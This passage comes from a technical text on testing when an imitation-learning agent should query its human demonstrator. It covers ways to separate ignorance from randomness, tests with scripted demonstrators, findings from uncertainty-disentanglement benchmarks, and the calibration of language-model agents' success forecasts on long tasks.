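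These experiments also don't test a human who chooses at random. On the familiar bend, an interval that contains 90% of the driver's steering angles is about 20 degrees wide even if the robot knows her policy exactly. With a threshold of 15 degrees, the robot would keep asking there forever, while a threshold of 25 would stop it from asking on a strange road where the total variance was the same but came mostly from ignorance. To calibrate ignorance separately from randomness, the designer needs pairs of independent answers to the same situation.

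## Testing a query rule before relying on it

An imitator can do well in an ordinary trial even if it asks for the wrong reasons, as entropy rules did on data with little noise. A useful test therefore has to vary the imitator's ignorance and the demonstrator's randomness separately. This is easiest with a program that plays the demonstrator, because the designer then knows the true probability of each action. The tests here suit an imitator that should match those probabilities, not one that has to find out what a person wants right now.

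### Four kinds of situation

Suppose the scripted demonstrator always goes left at some forks and tosses a fair coin at others. The designer trains the imitator on 100 visits to some forks of each kind and saves the remaining forks for the test. The demonstrator must toss the coin again on every visit, because the imitator could learn a fixed list of results. A fork's appearance also shouldn't reveal whether the demonstrator tosses a coin there.

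The table shows what would happen under two query rules if the imitator learned about each fork separately, starting from a *uniform prior*, which makes every probability of going left from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under the gain rule, the imitator asks with probability equal to three times the expected information gain (η = 3). Under the entropy rule, it asks whenever its forecast has more than half a bit of entropy.

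| Fork | Entropy of forecast (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | Gain rule asks | Entropy rule asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, always left | 0.08 | 0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Familiar, coin toss (50 left, 50 right so far) | 1 | 0.007 | 2% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, always left | 1 | 0.28 | 84% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, coin toss | 1 | 0.28 | 84% | 100% |

Under a sound rule, the imitator rarely asks the human at either familiar fork and often asks at both unfamiliar ones. On the first visit, it should ask equally often at the two unfamiliar forks, because it can't yet know where she tosses a coin. Other patterns indicate particular faults in the rule.

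| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Many queries at familiar coin-toss forks, few at familiar predictable ones | The score counts randomness as ignorance |
| Few queries at unfamiliar forks of either kind | The candidates agree without evidence, or the threshold is too high |
| More queries at unfamiliar coin-toss forks than at unfamiliar predictable ones, on the first visit | Something about the forks gives away which kind they are |
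| Many queries at familiar predictable forks | The threshold is too low, or the networks differ over details that don't matter |

During the count, the designer should record when the imitator would ask but not let it hand over control. Lin and colleagues point out that a score that controls interventions also determines which situations enter the data. If the imitator would have asked on none of 100 visits, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate of asking is below 3%.

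The test should include forks that are unfamiliar in different ways. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on white wines and checked how often a red wine got a higher ignorance score than a white one, where 50% is chance. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and the best methods scored the red wine higher about 98% of the time. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the red ones differed mainly in how their features combined. A method based on Gaussian processes fell from 98% to 53%, and an ensemble of neural networks from 97% to 67%. A designer who tested only with situations far from the training data would have missed this weakness.

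An imitator could also pass the four-situation test by asking wherever it has never been. The familiarity score that Keller and colleagues proposed for robots would pass this way, even though it drops almost to zero after a single demonstration. The designer has to track how the score changes as the human answers queries to catch this.

### How the score should fall as answers accumulate

Let *p* be the probability that the demonstrator goes left at a fork. With a uniform prior and *n* evenly split answers, the posterior density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*n*/2) (1 − *p*)^(*n*/2). Its variance is

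$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{4(n+3)}$$

The variance of her next choice, counting left as 1 and right as 0, stays at 1/4.

| Answers | Variance of *p* | Expected gain (bits) | Variance of next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0070 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | 0.25 |

The designer trains the imitator on 10, 100 and 1,000 answers from a fork where the demonstrator chooses by coin toss, and records the query rule's score each time. If the score doesn't fall, it isn't measuring ignorance. If it falls but levels off well above zero, it includes some of the demonstrator's randomness. If it is nearly zero after one answer, it measures novelty. Variance and information gain should fall about tenfold for each tenfold increase in answers, while a distance between policies should fall to about a third.

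The designer shouldn't require the same score at every familiar fork. After 100 answers, the variance of *p* is 0.0024 at the coin-toss fork but 0.00009 at a fork where she has always gone left. The imitator is less sure of *p* at the coin-toss fork because random answers narrow down a probability more slowly. The expected gain is nearly the same at both forks, so it is easier to compare across situations.

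*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that the mutual information falls on average as data accumulate, if answers are independent once the policy is known. The expected fall equals the information that the new answer gives about the next one, which can't be negative. A single answer can still raise a measure of ignorance. For example, a first right after ten lefts raises the variance of *p* from 0.0059 to 0.0093. The designer should therefore average the score over many runs.

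Trained networks don't always behave as the theorem requires. An early experiment, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), varied the size of the training set and found the expected pattern, with epistemic uncertainty falling as data increased and aleatoric uncertainty staying about the same. Fellaji and colleagues later tested ensembles, dropout and a method that predicts its own uncertainty. More data usually lowered the mutual information, but there were some clear exceptions. Epistemic uncertainty was also lower in larger models than in smaller ones trained on the same data, although a more flexible model should have more ways to fit the data and therefore more uncertainty.

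They blame poor approximations of the posterior, not mutual information itself. To fix this, they add a training term for ensembles, based on the idea that ignorance should be greatest when there are no data. In their experiments, the term restored both expected trends without reducing predictive accuracy.

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty sometimes collapses when there is very little training data. An imitator with this fault would fail to ask at the beginning, when it knows least. The data-growth test should therefore start with a handful of answers, and the designer should repeat it whenever the network gets bigger.

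### Removing the true policy from the list

Good results in the tests so far depend on the imitator being able to represent the scripted demonstrator's policy. The next test removes her policy from the list of candidates and checks whether the imitator becomes confident anyway. A designer can't delete a policy from a neural network, but can hide an input that the script uses or make the networks too small to learn the script.

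As in an earlier example, suppose she goes left 30% of the time, but the imitator has stopped asking because its only remaining candidate gives left a probability of 50%. To measure how wrong it is, Wizgall and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty by the expected excess error of the forecast that the system actually uses, averaged over everything that could still be true given the data. With squared error, this has two parts:

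$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{spread of what could be true}} + \underbrace{(\hat p - \bar p)^2}_{\text{gap}}$$

Here p̂ is the imitator's forecast, and p̄ is the average of *p* under a posterior that doesn't depend on the imitator's list. If the answers so far are 30 lefts and 70 rights, a uniform prior gives a posterior variance of 0.002 and a gap of 0.038. The gap accounts for 95% of the expected excess error, and the posterior variance doesn't include it.

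Existing methods tend to miss this gap. Wizgall and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real datasets so that they could compute the correct uncertainties. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks. Every method's epistemic score followed the spread more closely than it followed the full excess error. The rank correlation with the full excess error was between 0.16 and 0.69. All the tasks involved predicting a number, so the results may differ for an imitator that chooses among actions.

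No rule based on disagreement alone can pass this test. The designer runs it to check whether something else catches the error, such as questions asked at random times regardless of the score. At this fork, a standard statistical test on 50 answers to such questions would detect the difference between 30% and 50% almost 80% of the time. Without those answers, the imitator could go left too often indefinitely.

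### A human who changes her habits

A query rule that has correctly learned a person's habits may fail to detect when those habits change. To test for this, the designer changes the scripted person's choice at a familiar decision point without changing what the imitator observes.

Suppose the demonstrator has chosen between left and right at a fork by tossing a coin 100 times, going each way 50 times, and now always goes left. An imitator that assumes a fixed probability would need to see 408 lefts in a row before it predicted left with 90% probability. Under the gain rule with η = 3, it at first asks on about 2% of visits to this fork, and it asks less often as answers accumulate, so collecting 408 answers would take nearly 60,000 visits.

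Random questions on 5% of visits would reveal the change much sooner if the designer also checked recent answers for unlikely streaks. Collecting ten answers of "left" in a row would take about 200 visits. The reverse change is easier to notice. If she has gone left 100 times and starts tossing a coin, the imitator assigns her first right a probability of only about 1%, and random questions would turn up that answer after about 40 visits on average.

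The imitator passes if it queries more often soon after the human's habit changes and less often once it has learned the new habit. The designer also needs a control run in which the habit stays the same, because an imitator that reacts to every chance streak will keep interrupting a human who acts randomly. ConformalDAgger queried more often after a change of goal, but it also received answers it hadn't asked for. The test should show whether a rule can detect the change without such answers.

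### What benchmarks of uncertainty separation have found

Researchers have mostly tested the separation of ignorance from randomness on labelled pictures, not on imitators. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods. Twelve of them produce a range of forecasts, whose uncertainty can be split into average entropy and disagreement. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between these two measures was at least 0.78 for all twelve. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that none of the methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They accepted that some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet because its ambiguous pictures are also scarcer, but estimated that this scarcity explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

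Later work disputes that conclusion. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that if ignorance and randomness occur together in the data, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated the true values of both from repeated human labels and found a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. High correlations between the estimates are therefore weak evidence that a method has failed.

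de Jong and colleagues change one kind of uncertainty at a time instead. They first train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. Then they shuffle between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric one. They also show why a test needs both steps. Total uncertainty rises when data are scarce and also when labels are noisy, so a score that doesn't separate anything could pass each half of a test that only checks for the expected rise.

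An ensemble of ten networks did best when the researchers used mutual information as its epistemic score. The score fell reliably as the data grew and changed only slightly when the labels were shuffled. Measuring variance in the networks' raw outputs, before they become probabilities, did much worse because that epistemic score rose with label noise. A query rule based on it would ask too many questions of a human who acts randomly.

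The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was less reliable, because it usually rose as the data grew. A correct learner would show some of the same rise, although de Jong and colleagues count it as a failure. With the uniform prior, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) rises from 0.167 before any answers to 0.248 after 100 evenly split ones. An unreliable aleatoric estimate also matters less for a query rule that uses only the ensemble's disagreement.

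*Not Just How Much, But Where* reduces this kind of test to one number. It replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divides the percentage rise in the epistemic score by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score. A ratio of 0 means the added noise did not change the epistemic score, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. A designer could calculate the same ratio for an imitator by increasing the scripted demonstrator's randomness in steps.

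Wizgall and colleagues, who knew the correct values, also found less mixing than the early benchmark suggested. In their data, the true spread and the true randomness had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary ensemble's estimates of them. Some other methods mixed the two badly, including one based on decision trees whose estimates were perfectly correlated.

The ranking of methods also depends on the task. Paplhám and colleagues scored 14 methods by how well they identified *regret*, the part of a model's error that a perfect predictor would avoid. On CIFAR-10H, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with both the ranking for detecting unfamiliar pictures of a similar kind and the ranking for choosing useful pictures to label. On other datasets, choosing the pictures with the most regret often gave no better training data than choosing at random. A designer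 who wants queries to prevent mistakes should therefore not judge a rule only by how quickly the imitator learns from the answers.

### Why predicting failure is a different test

The most common test of an uncertainty score is whether it predicts errors. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that researchers typically judge scores for language models by how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues likewise judged Diff-DAgger partly by whether it asked the human for help in episodes that were going to fail.

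This can favour the wrong query rule. Suppose an imitator's choices are split evenly among the three groups below, and an error is a choice that differs from the demonstrator's.

| Situation | Error rate | Ignorance | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, predictable | 0% | Low | Low |
| Familiar, coin toss | 50% | Low | Highest |
| Unfamiliar, predictable | 30% | High | Medium |

If the designer picks one error and one correct choice at random, total uncertainty is higher for the error 78% of the time, counting ties as half. A perfect measure of ignorance is higher for the error only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Ignorance is still the right trigger for an imitator that should match the demonstrator's probabilities.

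Paplhám and colleagues prove the general version for a system that may decline to answer. The best score for deciding when to decline is total uncertainty if the goal is the fewest errors among the answers given, and the epistemic part alone if the goal is the least regret. On CIFAR-10H, the two goals ranked the 14 methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, because the pictures with the most total error were nearly always the ones with the most regret. Data like these can't show whether a method separates ignorance from randomness. Total error and regret diverged on two other datasets, but combining a method's separate estimates was only slightly better than using the best single estimate.

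Experiments with language models also show that uncertainty scores mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question has several valid answers, the scores for correct replies rise towards those for wrong ones. When the question itself is ambiguous, the scores are too low, because the model settles on one reading and answers confidently. The models almost never asked for clarification. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity helps predict errors with every model and uncertainty score it tested. It attributes this to the scores containing both kinds of uncertainty.

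For systems that carry out many steps, Lin and colleagues propose a way to test forecasts of success during a task. At each step, the system states the probability that it will complete the task. The researchers sort these forecasts into ten bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its success rate:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\big|$$

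where *n*ₘ is the number of forecasts in bin *m* and *n* is the total. The name stands for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, and a lower value is better.

The tests used HotpotQA, where the system looks up facts to answer questions in at most six steps, and ALFWorld, a simulated household with up to 50 steps per task. The last two columns give the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

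| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in a task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. For both Qwen models, a single overall score hid the shift from underconfidence early in a task to overconfidence late in it. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each stage.

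They also compared the models' forecasts with a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, the baseline ranked a successful run above a failed one about 76% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen's forecasts and 29% for Llama's, which were usually higher in runs that failed. Recalibrating Llama's forecasts cut the TC-ECE almost to zero, but only by making the forecasts nearly constant at the average success rate, so they no longer indicated which runs would fail. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't make a score useful for deciding when to ask.

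The protocol doesn't test for the difference between ignorance and randomness, and Lin and colleagues don't claim that it does. Suppose a shopping assistant forecasts a 60% chance of success on each of two errands. The first might fail because the shop is out of stock two days in five, and the second because the assistant doesn't know which brand the user wants. Both forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, but asking the user helps only with the second.

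The ALFWorld runs show how early a query may need to come. In runs with at least one error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models rated their confidence in the action at that step at about 85%. The model later undid the damage in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because the repairs had used up too many of the 50 steps. A test for an imitator that works on long tasks should therefore record whether each query came before the first serious mistake, as well as how often the imitator asked.
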